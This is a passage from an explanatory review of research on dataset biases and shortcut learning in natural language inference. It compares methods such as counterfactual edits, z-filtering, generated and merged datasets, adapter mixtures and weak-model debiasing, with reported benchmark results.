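
Edited examples may add less information because they repeat most of an existing sentence. The set with edits contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

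The edits also hurt performance on the stress test that adds "and false is not true". The model trained with them did worse than the models trained on ordinary examples, and even worse than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits did harm beyond taking the place of better examples. Huang and colleagues suspected that the workers' edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

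Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, confirmed this by counting labels. Most hypotheses with a negation word were already contradictions, and the edits raised that share. The edits also raised the share of entailments among pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise.

A RoBERTa model trained on the edited data scored 49.6% on the negation stress test, compared with 57.5% for one trained on ordinary examples. On natural MNLI items that have a negation word in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, the model trained on edited data scored 55.7% and the other scored 63.3%.

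The edits reduced one bias by pairing the same hypothesis with different labels, but strengthened two others. Word overlap remained a serious problem with or without the edits, since both models scored below 10% on the non-entailment items in HANS.

### How edits can hide useful information

Joshi and He also explain why edits can stop a model from learning something it otherwise would. Suppose a premise mentions a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The original hypothesis, which the premise entails, says that the two children are eating something. A worker changes *eating* to *drinking* to create a contradiction.

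In this pair of examples, every word except the verb occurs once with each label. A model that learns from word counts would therefore learn to rely only on the verb. It would then fail on a hypothesis in which *three* children were eating, because *two* had been as uninformative about the label as *near* or *the*.

When an edit changes an example's label, every word it leaves unchanged appears equally often with the old label and the new one. This can remove a dataset bias, but it can also hide a real reason for the label. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that if the edits cover too little of the useful information, a model trained on them can do worse than one trained without them.

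To test the idea on real data, they sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half original and half edited. The table gives the accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
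| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on word replacements improved accuracy on that type by 4.5 points but lowered it on the other five types. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on changes to negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other types, probably because phrase replacements include a wider range of changes.

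The scores vary by several points between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the general pattern fits the theory and is similar to the results on the Liu suite, where an augmentation helped most on the test that resembled it.

The variety of edits matters as well as their number. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and increased the number of edit types, accuracy on MNLI rose. Collecting more edits from the same workers had less effect. Training on edited data worked better than training on ordinary SNLI data up to about 2,000 examples, but worse beyond that. The workers seem to have kept making the same kinds of change, while new ordinary examples continued to add variety.

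Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, BERT was about as accurate when trained on edited data (60.2%) as on ordinary data (59.7%), but RoBERTa was less accurate with edited data (70.0%) than with ordinary data (73.8%).

### Counterfactual examples written by language models

Large language models can edit examples faster than people can, and researchers can instruct them to vary the changes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) started with the two-word phrases in SNLI hypotheses most closely tied to one label, such as *nobody is* and *is sleeping*. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then rewrote the premises to change the labels, without changing the hypotheses. An example stayed in the set only if two language models both approved it.

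The test counted a pair as correct only if the model labelled both the original and the edited example correctly. Further training on the edits raised the score of ELECTRA-Small, a small network similar to BERT, from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled for each pass through the data, kept the same gain and limited the loss to one percentage point.

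But the test examples came from the same procedure as the training examples and contained many of the same phrases. Román Jaimes did not test whether other biases had become stronger.

The edits create a new imbalance. They turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa, and split the neutral examples between those two labels, so no edited example is neutral. The phrase *nobody is* may now be equally likely to appear in a contradiction or an entailment, but it still shows that the label is not neutral. A hypothesis-only model scored 49.3% on the edited test set, compared with 41.7% for always giving the most frequent label, so the hypotheses still contained some clues to the label.

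Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) ran a broader test in *DISCO*, testing their edits on all seven columns of the Liu suite. For each premise, their program removed one phrase at a time and prompted GPT-3 to fill the gap so that a different label would apply. It discarded results that had too much word overlap or used negation as an easy way to change the label, the two problems that Joshi and He had found in human edits. The researchers then used a stronger NLI model to keep only the edits that made the intended label much more probable.

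Training with the resulting set of about 75,000 examples raised the average score on the suite's tests by about six points over models trained on SNLI or WANLI without the edits. The edits were also more varied than the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues, scoring 0.23 compared with 0.79 on a measure of how much the new texts repeat one another.

Variety seems to have mattered more here than perfect labels. In a sample of 510 examples, annotators agreed with the intended label for 83% of GPT-3's edits, about the same as for the human edits. The synonym substitutions had a similar error rate, yet they lowered BERT's average score on the suite. The two experiments used different models and training data, but the contrast suggests that augmentation with many wrong labels can still help if it breaks the link between clues and labels in enough different ways.

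It is unclear how much of the gain came from the edits themselves, because a stronger model had also influenced the training labels. This happened with text swap too, but here the model did it by choosing which examples to keep. Filtering also matters when a model writes whole new examples. Wu and colleagues warned that adding such examples to SNLI without filtering them would strengthen the dataset's existing biases, because the generator had learned them too.

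## Can generated, filtered or merged data reduce several biases at once?

Training examples that weaken one clue can strengthen another, as human edits did with negation. A more general approach is to measure many clues in a dataset at once and choose new examples that weaken the strongest ones. This requires a rule for deciding when a clue is too strong.

### How strong can a clue be?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. In NLI, every word would have to occur equally often with all three labels:

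p(label | word) = 1/3, for every word and every label

In natural text, a single word can predict the label. Most film reviews containing *amazing* are positive, for example. But a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, so Gardner and colleagues argue that a model should not be able to score well on a dataset for testing understanding by doing so.

They also explain why collecting more data does not help. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer thinks of examples in which a word is equally common with both. The writer then discards a proportion r of the examples that combine the word with the second label. Among the word's remaining examples, the share with the first label is

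1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is one half, the share is two thirds. More examples from the same writer leave the share at two thirds and only make it easier to distinguish from one half. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but not if they all learned the same habit from the instructions.

To find such clues, Gardner and colleagues use a z-statistic. If a word occurs in n examples and a proportion p̂ of them have a certain label, then

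z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3) / n)

Suppose a word occurs in 300 examples and 240 of them are contradictions. Without bias, one would expect about 100, with a standard deviation of 8.2. The actual count is 140 higher, so z is about 17.

The statistic depends on both how strong a clue is and how often it occurs. A word with 24 contradictions in 30 examples has the same proportion, 80%, but a z of only 5.4. A word with 6,000 contradictions in 15,000 examples has a proportion of 40%, but its z is also about 17.

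In SNLI, the two words with the highest z for "neutral" are *for* and *to*, though neither obviously suggests that label. Gardner and colleagues tested whether high-z words affect a model by training ALBERT, a network similar to BERT, on SNLI and then giving it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. ALBERT gave the label more probability when it saw the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. But one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect may be different in full sentences.

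Under the same theory, about half of all edits should change the example's label. This rule applies to the edited examples alone. Suppose a word occurs in 100 examples, 80 of them positive, and every edit keeps the word. If half the edits change the label, the edited set has 50 positive examples and is balanced, but the original and edited examples together are still 65% positive. If every edit changes the label, the edited set is only 20% positive, but the combined set is balanced. The better approach therefore depends on whether the originals stay in the training set.

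### Generating examples and filtering out the clues

Wu and colleagues used z-statistics to build new versions of SNLI and MNLI. For MNLI, they proceeded as follows:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI text generator, to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. Because the sentences often did not fit the label, they also trained it to make each hypothesis less probable after a wrong label.
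2. They trained the generator again to avoid the dataset's strongest clues. In their SNLI version, the final filter would otherwise have removed about 85% of the generated examples.
3. They generated four million examples and applied a consistency filter. A RoBERTa-large model trained on MNLI had to give the intended label a probability above 0.95.
4. They removed examples with overly strong clues, a step they call z-filtering.

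Z-filtering builds the new dataset in batches. Before each batch, it calculates z-statistics for the examples accepted so far and lists the 20 features with the highest z for each label. It then rejects any new example that has both a listed feature and the corresponding label. The features are single words, two-word phrases, the length of the hypothesis, the length ratio and word overlap between the two sentences, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT.

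For example, if *nobody* is on the list for contradiction, the program rejects new contradictions containing *nobody* but can still accept entailments and neutral examples with the word. The share of contradictions among examples containing *nobody* then falls until other features have a higher z. Removing every easy example would be more drastic, and Gardner and colleagues warned that it could almost eliminate *nobody* from SNLI.

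In the original SNLI, the hypothesis-only model's answer had a z-statistic above 420 for every label. High word overlap had a z of 123 for entailment, and the word *sleeping* had a z of 93 for contradiction. In one filtered version, no feature had a z above 17.5. The clues were much weaker but still detectable, since a z of about 5 is enough for statistical significance even when testing all 28,000 words in SNLI.

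Wu and colleagues combined the original and generated examples in three ways:

- Z-Aug keeps all of MNLI and adds generated examples that avoid its strongest clues.
- Par-Z filters MNLI and the generated examples separately, then merges them.
- Seq-Z filters MNLI first, then adds generated examples that avoid the clues remaining in the growing dataset.

Each version has about 740,000 examples, almost twice as many as MNLI. The table gives the average accuracy of five BERT-base models.

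| Test | MNLI | Z-Aug | Par-Z | Seq-Z | Gain with Seq-Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 70.3 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 71.7 | +1.4 |
| PI-SP | 73.7 | 76.1 | 78.7 | 77.8 | +4.1 |
| IS-SD | 53.5 | 61.8 | 64.5 | 66.9 | +13.4 |
| IS-CS | 64.8 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 71.1 | +6.3 |
| LI-LI | 85.5 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 89.1 | +3.6 |
| LI-TS | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 82.3 | +0.7 |
| ST | 69.2 | 70.1 | 69.6 | 69.3 | +0.1 |
| Average | 71.2 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 | +4.2 |

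All three versions improved every score, whereas training against a single bias had raised some scores and lowered others. But the gains were uneven: with Seq-Z, almost half of the total improvement came from IS-SD, and the other six scores rose by an average of 2.7 points. The IS-SD baseline was also unusually low, about ten points below the one in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The largest gains are mostly on tests related to the filtered features, which are overlap for IS-SD and LI-LI and clues in the hypothesis for PI-SP. The filter does not target tautologies or spelling mistakes, which may be why ST hardly changed. On LI-TS, the swap already puts sentences without the crowd workers' clues in the hypothesis position, so there may be little left for the filter to improve. The 6.3-point gain on IS-CS is more surprising because the filtered features did not include misleading word pairs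 across the two sentences.

Choosing between the three versions involves a trade-off between accuracy on matched MNLI and the suite average. MNLI accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.6% with Seq-Z but rose to 84.7% with Z-Aug, whose suite average is about one point lower than Seq-Z's.

### What produced the gains?

The improvement could come from more examples, RoBERTa's consistency filter or weaker clues. Wu and colleagues investigated this for SNLI by training BERT-base on different datasets and testing it on PI-CD.

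| Training data | Examples | SNLI test (%) | PI-CD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| SNLI after z-filtering, nothing added | 127,000 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| SNLI and examples from the first generator | 3.7 million | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| SNLI and examples from the retrained generator | 2.6 million | 90.9 | 82.0 |
| Seq-Z | 928,000 | 88.1 | 82.8 |

More than three million extra examples from the first generator raised the PI-CD score by only half a point, although they had all passed the consistency filter. Retraining the generator to avoid clues helped more, and Seq-Z did best despite having far fewer examples. Weakening the clues therefore seems to have helped more than adding data.

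The consistency filter still helped. BERT trained only on 549,000 generated examples scored 80.4% on PI-CD with the filter and 76.1% without it. These experiments cover only PI-CD, so they do not explain the much larger gain on IS-SD.

Stronger models benefited less. With Z-Aug, the suite average rose by 3.1 points for BERT-base, 2.3 for RoBERTa-base and 0.9 for RoBERTa-large.

### Finding biased examples without a list of clues

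Z-filtering can only target features that somebody has listed. To find biased examples without such a list, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, trained GPT-2 large on only 2,000 MNLI examples, assuming that a model given so little data would learn mainly superficial clues. The higher the probability this model gives to an example's correct label, the more biased they consider the example.

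They then repeated these steps five times:

1. Sort all examples by their bias score and divide them into five equal groups.
2. Train a generator to write sentence pairs for a given label and bias group.
3. Have it write 200,000 pairs for the two least biased groups.
4. Remove pairs whose labels seem wrong, and add the rest to the training set.

The final training set had about a million examples, roughly 600,000 of them new. Requesting only the least biased group made the examples repetitive. For instance, many premises simply negated the hypothesis with *not*. This lowered the HANS score from 71.7% to 69.5%. Without the bias groups, the score was 63.1%, only about two points above ordinary BERT-base, so the extra data alone had little effect.

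BERT-base averaged 76.4% on the suite with IBADR, one point more than with Seq-Z. IBADR gave higher scores than Seq-Z on IS-SD (71.7%), LI-LI (91.4%) and ST (71.9%), but lower scores on PI-SP (76.3%) and IS-CS (68.8%). BERT-base with IBADR also reached 85.2% on matched MNLI, so IBADR avoided Seq-Z's loss of ordinary accuracy.

IBADR's improvement on IS-SD is smaller than the suite results suggest. In those results, Wang and colleagues give ordinary BERT-base a score of 53.5%, the same as in Wu and colleagues' results. But in Wang and colleagues' separate HANS experiment, which uses the same test items, ordinary BERT-base scored 61.2%. Changing only this baseline reduces IBADR's gain on IS-SD from 18.2 points to 10.5, and its average gain on the suite from 5.2 points to about 4.1.

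IBADR also helped stronger models less, adding 2.1 points to the suite average for BERT-large, 1.5 for RoBERTa-base and 0.7 for RoBERTa-large. It needs no list of clues, but it can find only those that a model learns from 2,000 examples. Weak but common clues, such as *for* and *to*, probably take more data to learn.

### Can a dataset be too balanced?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot remove every misleading clue without also removing what a model needs to learn. They give an example with four training phrases, labelled by whether they express a positive or negative opinion:

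| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word is a clue. But a model can memorize that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, and then longer combinations.

But combinations of features also contain the real information. In the artificial dataset of code words described earlier, no single code word predicts the label, but each pair determines it. If every pair occurred equally often with all three labels, the dataset would contain no information about the label. More generally, if the longest text in a dataset has n features, balancing every combination of up to n features removes all information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate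 amount of balancing would remove all the misleading clues and keep enough useful information.

They also argue that some imperfect clues are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and it is reasonable to assume this unless a text indicates otherwise. A model trained only on balanced data might lack such default assumptions.

Z-filtering leaves a dataset far from completely balanced. Wu and colleagues treated words in the premise and the hypothesis as separate features, so a model can still learn that *dog* in one sentence supports *animal* in the other. But misleading pairs, such as *camera* and *crying*, can remain too. The lower MNLI accuracy with Seq-Z may reflect a loss of useful information, or only the loss of clues that also work on MNLI's test set.

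Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some misleading clues and improve results on new data. As alternatives, they suggest adding examples in which negation, sarcasm or other context changes a word's effect. They also suggest letting models decline to answer and replacing large training sets with a few examples.

### New clues from language models

More capable generators do not necessarily write less biased data. Of the three models that Proebsting and Poliak tested, GPT-4 left the strongest clues to the label in its hypotheses. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 96% of GPT-4's examples correctly, compared with 91% of Llama 2's and 86% of Mistral 7B's.

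In a sample of 300 pairs from each dataset, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. Because few labels were wrong, a filter that only checks labels would leave most of the clues in place.

Some of the clues are single words. *Swimming* occurs 16,281 times in the training hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, and 92% of those are contradictions (z ≈ 159). In an SNLI subset of the same size, *sleeping* has a z of about 45. A Naive Bayes classifier with ten words as features scored above 60% on each of the three model-written datasets.

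The clues also resemble those in human-written data. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), a hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's examples, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Mixing such examples into SNLI would therefore probably reinforce existing clues. But Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt and did not test whether training on the generated data makes models less robust.

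### Adding human or automatic checks

The procedure for generating data seems to matter as much as the generator. In *WANLI*, Liu (not the Liu of the suite), Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write new examples and people to decide on the labels. They started with MNLI examples on which a RoBERTa-large model's confidence had varied most during training. For each one, they found four others with the same label that the model represented similarly, and these often required similar reasoning. GPT-3 then wrote new examples modelled on the five.

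One MNLI example pairs a 5% chance that a part has no defects with a 95% chance that it has a defect. GPT-3 adapted this into a premise that 1% of seats are vacant and a hypothesis that 99% are occupied.

The researchers kept the half of the new examples on which RoBERTa's predictions had varied most. Two crowd workers then labelled each example and could revise or discard it. GPT-3 had generated each pair to fit an intended label, but the final label came from the workers, who had read the finished pair.

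WANLI has 107,885 examples, of which workers revised 3.5%. RoBERTa-large did better on eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI than on MNLI, which is about four times larger, including by 11 points on HANS. Elazar and colleagues found that WANLI's hypotheses contain much weaker clues to the label than MNLI's. Many of the outside tests came from other tasks, such as question answering and fact-checking, so these results do not show how WANLI affects each bias in the Liu suite.

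For DISCO, whose edited premises raised the suite average by about six points, Chen and colleagues relied on an automatic check instead of human labels. Their filtering model calculated how much an edit changed the probability of the intended label:

shift = p(new label | new premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | old premise, hypothesis)

If an edit raises the probability of "contradiction" from 0.05 to 0.90, for example, the shift is 0.85 and the edit probably worked. This check was less reliable for edits meant to create a contradiction. Annotators confirmed only 76% to 79% of them, compared with about 86% of similar human edits. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 often added details that made a pair neutral instead.

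DISCO used about a tenth as many examples as Wu and colleagues' datasets but produced a larger average gain. The two projects used different training data and models, so this does not show that edited examples are ten times as useful.

### Merging existing datasets

Another option is to combine datasets that people built in different ways, in the hope that a clue in one will be weaker or absent in another. Liu and colleagues, who assembled the suite, merged SNLI and MNLI with two further datasets:

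- Diverse NLI (DNLI) has about 250,000 training examples, which researchers made by converting data from other language tasks into NLI pairs.
- Adversarial NLI (ANLI) has about 163,000 training examples, which people wrote over several rounds to make trained models fail.

The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-base as they added each dataset.

| Test | MNLI | + SNLI | + DNLI | + ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
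| PI-CD | 76.6 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| PI-SP | 80.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| IS-SD | 72.0 | 73.3 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| IS-CS | 74.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| LI-LI | 89.6 | 91.8 | 92.1 | 94.7 |
| LI-TS | 85.3 | 85.6 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| ST | 66.4 | 67.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Average | 77.8 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 87.7 |

With all four datasets, the average score was 2.9 points higher than with MNLI alone, and no score was lower. But more than half of the total gain came from PI-CD and LI-LI, the two tests drawn wholly or mainly from SNLI, so the gain does not necessarily mean that the model relied less on shortcuts. The other five scores rose by an average of 1.8 points.

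DNLI had almost no effect on the average score, while ANLI raised it by 1.4 points with fewer examples. ANLI improved six of the seven scores, and the seventh fell by 0.1 points. This is probably because ANLI's writers were trying to fool trained models. If a model relied on word overlap or negation, the writers could fool it with examples on which that shortcut failed. Such examples are rare in ordinary data, and the writers did not need to know in advance which shortcuts the model used.

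Converted data may not contain many such counterexamples. DNLI also has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model cannot learn from it to tell neutral pairs from contradictions. A RoBERTa-base model trained on DNLI alone scored 12.6% on LI-LI, where about 90% of the items are contradictions, and averaged 44.2% on the suite. One trained on ANLI alone scored 92.6% on LI-LI and averaged 70.2% on the suite.

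Liu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the smaller datasets or to those that produced better models. These methods averaged 80.5% and 80.2% respectively, no better than simple merging. For RoBERTa-large, merging all four datasets left the IS-SD score almost unchanged, at 79.6% compared with 80.0% for MNLI alone. Liu and colleagues always added ANLI after DNLI, so it is unclear whether three datasets, with ANLI in place of DNLI, could have matched the full mixture.

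## Can one training method handle several biases, known or unknown?

Filtering and merging change the training data as a whole. Other researchers keep MNLI and change the model or the training procedure, hoping a single system can resist several biases. Some methods need a special training set for each known bias, while others try to detect biases nobody has identified beforehand.

### A mixture of small modules

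An adapter is a small trainable module that researchers insert between the layers of an existing network while keeping the network's own weights fixed. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *SMoA*, use several adapters at once, in the hope that each will specialize in a different bias. (The name stands for "sparse mixture of adapters", and this Liu did not work on the suite.)

They started with a RoBERTa-base model already trained on MNLI and placed five adapters after each of its attention and feed-forward layers. At each of these points, a gate scores the five adapters for the current input x, keeps the two with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights:

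output = g₁ · a₁(x) + g₂ · a₂(x), where (g₁, g₂) = softmax(two highest scores)

If the scores are 2, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and −1, the first two adapters get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other three have no effect.

Only the adapters and gates learn from the new training data, which combines three sets:

- HARD has 40,500 MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa-large got wrong.
- LLS has 37,065 MNLI examples without any "biased" word, meaning one that occurs at least three times and has the same label in at least 38.5% of its examples.
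- The HANS set has 3,261 examples from the training data that accompany the HANS test.

The table gives the scores of RoBERTa-base trained on MNLI alone, and the change in percentage points after further training. The further training changed the whole network in every column except the last.

| Test | MNLI alone (%) | HARD | HANS | LLS | All three | All three, SMoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
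| PI-CD | 75.9 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| PI-SP | 79.5 | +6.5 | −0.5 | −2.4 | +3.8 | +4.9 |
| IS-SD | 71.5 | +3.1 | +15.7 | +4.0 | +14.8 | +15.4 |
| IS-CS | 71.8 | +2.6 | −1.7 | +0.3 | +2.9 | +5.9 |
| LI-LI | 89.3 | +0.8 | −0.6 | −1.7 | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| LI-TS | 85.0 | +0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| ST | 72.4 | −5.1 | −0.8 | −2.5 | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| Average | 77.9 | +1.1 | +1.2 | −0.5 | +2.3 | +3.5 |
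| MNLI | 87.4 | −3.5 | −1.8 | −0.9 | −2.4 | −2.3 |

SMoA raised the suite average from 77.9% to 81.4%, but IS-SD accounts for 63% of the total gain. The other six scores rose by an average of 1.5 points.

Training on a single set had side effects like those of training against a single bias. Training on HANS alone raised IS-SD by 15.7 points and lowered every other score. Training on HARD alone raised PI-SP by 6.5 points but lowered ST by 5.1 and MNLI accuracy by 3.5, possibly because of over-correction. The hypothesis-only model is wrong on every HARD example, so a network can learn to answer against the usual clues. That would help on PI-SP, where all the listed patterns suggest a wrong label, and hurt on ordinary MNLI, where such patterns usually suggest the right one.

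Most of SMoA's improvement came from the data. Ordinary training of the whole network on the same three sets gained 2.3 points, and a single adapter at each position gained about 3.0. The mixture and its gate therefore added about half a point, mainly from about 20 items on IS-CS. Liu, Yan and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs for these RoBERTa models, so the extra half point could be due to chance.

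The losses on MNLI and ST also seem avoidable. When the researchers trained SMoA on the three sets and MNLI together, it averaged 80.8%. No suite score fell by more than 0.2 points, and MNLI accuracy rose slightly, to 87.9%.

Correlations between the gates' adapter selections offer some evidence of specialization. In the last layer, the gate selected similar adapters for PI-CD and PI-SP (a correlation of 0.9) but not for HANS and the negation stress test (−0.23). However, the gate may be sorting sentences by style, since PI-CD and PI-SP both contain ordinary crowd-written sentences, while HANS contains sentences generated from templates.

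SMoA takes little storage because it trains only 3.6% of the parameters. But its predictions took 2.7 times as long as the ordinary model's, so it saves little time over running three separate models, as the suite's ensemble does. Handling a new bias would also require retraining the adapters.

### What does a gain on HANS mean after training on HANS?

The inoculation experiments of Liu, Schwartz and Smith help to interpret SMoA's gain on HANS. When they train a model on a few examples of a test's own kind, they distinguish three outcomes:

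- Accuracy on the difficult test recovers and ordinary accuracy stays high. The original training data probably lacked such examples.
- Neither score changes. The model probably cannot learn what the test requires, at least from a few examples.
- Ordinary accuracy falls. The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance in their balance of labels or in the clues they contain.

Their reading comprehension experiment shows how a model can improve on a difficult test without gaining the intended skill. The test adds a distracting sentence to each passage. After training on 400 such passages, a network called BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its scores on the ordinary and difficult tests, but its ordinary score fell substantially. Because the distracting sentence always came last, the network could have learned to ignore the end of the passage.

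SMoA's HANS experiment is similar, though it used more examples. Training on 3,261 new examples, less than 1% of the size of MNLI, closed the 16-point gap between RoBERTa's MNLI and IS-SD scores but lowered its MNLI score by 1.8 points. RoBERTa can evidently learn the constructions in HANS, and its earlier errors came largely from a lack of such examples.

But this does not show that the model stopped relying on overlap in general. LI-LI also contains many pairs with high overlap and no entailment, and the model's score on it fell by 0.6 points after training on HANS. Its score on IS-CS, which requires attention to how words combine in ordinary sentences, fell by 1.7 points. The smaller IS-SD gains from HARD and LLS are better evidence of a general improvement, because neither set contains HANS sentences.

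*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar trade-off for a RoBERTa-large model that judged statements about tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved accuracy on the altered test items but lowered it on the original ones.

With BERT-base, SMoA averaged 78.1% on the suite, compared with 75.4% for Wu and colleagues' Seq-Z dataset, which contains no HANS examples. Without IS-SD, Seq-Z scored slightly higher, averaging 76.9% on the other six tests compared with 76.4% for SMoA.

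### Spreading the model's attention

The method in *MiMu* needs neither a list of biases nor special training sets. It trains two copies of the same network, one after the other, and relies on attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a network draws on each word.

1. The source model learns from the labels with an added penalty, the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the correct ones. This is meant to reduce overconfident mistakes.
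2. The target model learns from both the labels and the source model's probabilities. During training, the program hides 10% to 20% of the attention positions at random, so that the target model cannot always depend on the same few words.
3. At the remaining positions, a further penalty keeps the target model's attention weights close to the source model's.
4. A final adjustment brings the target model's probabilities closer to its actual accuracy.

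The squared penalty is smallest when a model is confident and right. A model that relies on a shortcut is also confident and right on most of the training data, so the penalty does not single out shortcuts. Hiding positions affects a clue that depends on one word, such as *nobody*, more directly than it affects overlap, which is spread across both sentences.

MiMu nevertheless raised BERT-base's HANS score from 61.5% to 70.7%. MNLI accuracy fell by 1.0 point on the matched set and rose by 0.4 points on the mismatched set. Removing the first step lowered the HANS score to 68.8%, and removing the target model's special training lowered it to 65.5%, so both parts seem to help.

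The results on question pairs were more mixed. On pairs chosen for their high overlap, accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 23.2% to 54.6%, but accuracy on duplicates fell from 85.2% to 69.8%, so part of the gain must come from the model predicting "not duplicate" more often.

The researchers used only one adversarial NLI test, HANS, so their evidence about several shortcuts comes from image classification. They added a different watermark to each class of training picture, then tested a classifier on pictures with misleading backgrounds, watermarks or both.

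| Test pictures (nine classes) | Ordinary training (%) | MiMu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training pictures | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Random background | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Random watermark | 73.6 | 80.4 |
| Both random | 74.2 | 78.7 |

MiMu improved accuracy on all three kinds of misleading picture, whereas none of the nine methods it was compared with gained more than 0.6 points on any of them. On a second set with 200 classes, it gained about two to four points when backgrounds, textures or watermarks changed. These results are encouraging because reducing one shortcut did not visibly strengthen another, but they do not show that the same would happen with overlap, negation and length in NLI.

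### Weak models as detectors

In 2020, two groups replaced the bias-only model with a weak model that receives both complete sentences. They assumed this model would learn the easiest clues first.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested this assumption by adding to some MNLI hypotheses a number that usually revealed the label. Early in training, BERT got nearly every example right when the number matched the label and nearly every example wrong when it did not. To build a detector for real biases, they trained BERT-base on only 2,000 MNLI examples, with three passes to make its predictions confident. After a single pass through 5,000 examples, a model's predictions were too uncertain to separate easy examples from hard ones.

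The detector worked about as well as a model designed for overlap. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS. Three debiasing methods (reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation) scored between 67.7% and 68.6% with the detector, and between 67.9% and 69.2% when researchers specified the bias.

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead used TinyBERT, which has about 4 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million, and trained it on all of MNLI. They then examined 1,000 training examples that it had confidently got wrong. It had labelled 46% of them "contradiction", nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis, and 51% "entailment", mostly with high word overlap. They also noticed that words such as *dull* and *boring* often led it to predict "contradiction".

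The table shows the results of using TinyBERT in product of experts, averaged over six runs. The last row adds the ordinary training loss, with a weight of 0.3.

| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS, entailment (%) | HANS, non-entailment (%) | Hypothesis-hard MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | 66.9 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| BERT-base, ordinary training | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
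| BERT-base, with ordinary loss added | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 77.6 |

TinyBERT had learned both the negation and overlap biases, but the method helped mostly with overlap. Accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS more than doubled, while accuracy on the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong hardly changed. Overall MNLI accuracy fell by three points, so the smaller change on those items may mean that reliance on hypothesis clues decreased slightly.

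The method also depends on how weak the detector is. With a 41-million-parameter detector, BERT-base scored 97% on HANS's non-entailment items but only 3% on the entailment items and 28% on MNLI. A strong detector solves many examples without relying on bias, so the main model learns mostly from the detector's remaining mistakes and ends up contradicting it.

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) later removed the need for a separate detector. Their *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* derives the bias model from the main model's early layers and trains the two together.

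### Asking a language model to name the shortcuts

A weak model shows which examples are suspicious without saying why. UNMASK, a program by Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, produces explicit rules that people can read and run:

1. GPT-4o reads batches from a sample of 5,000 MNLI examples without their labels. It proposes superficial patterns, each with a line of Python code that checks whether an example has the pattern.
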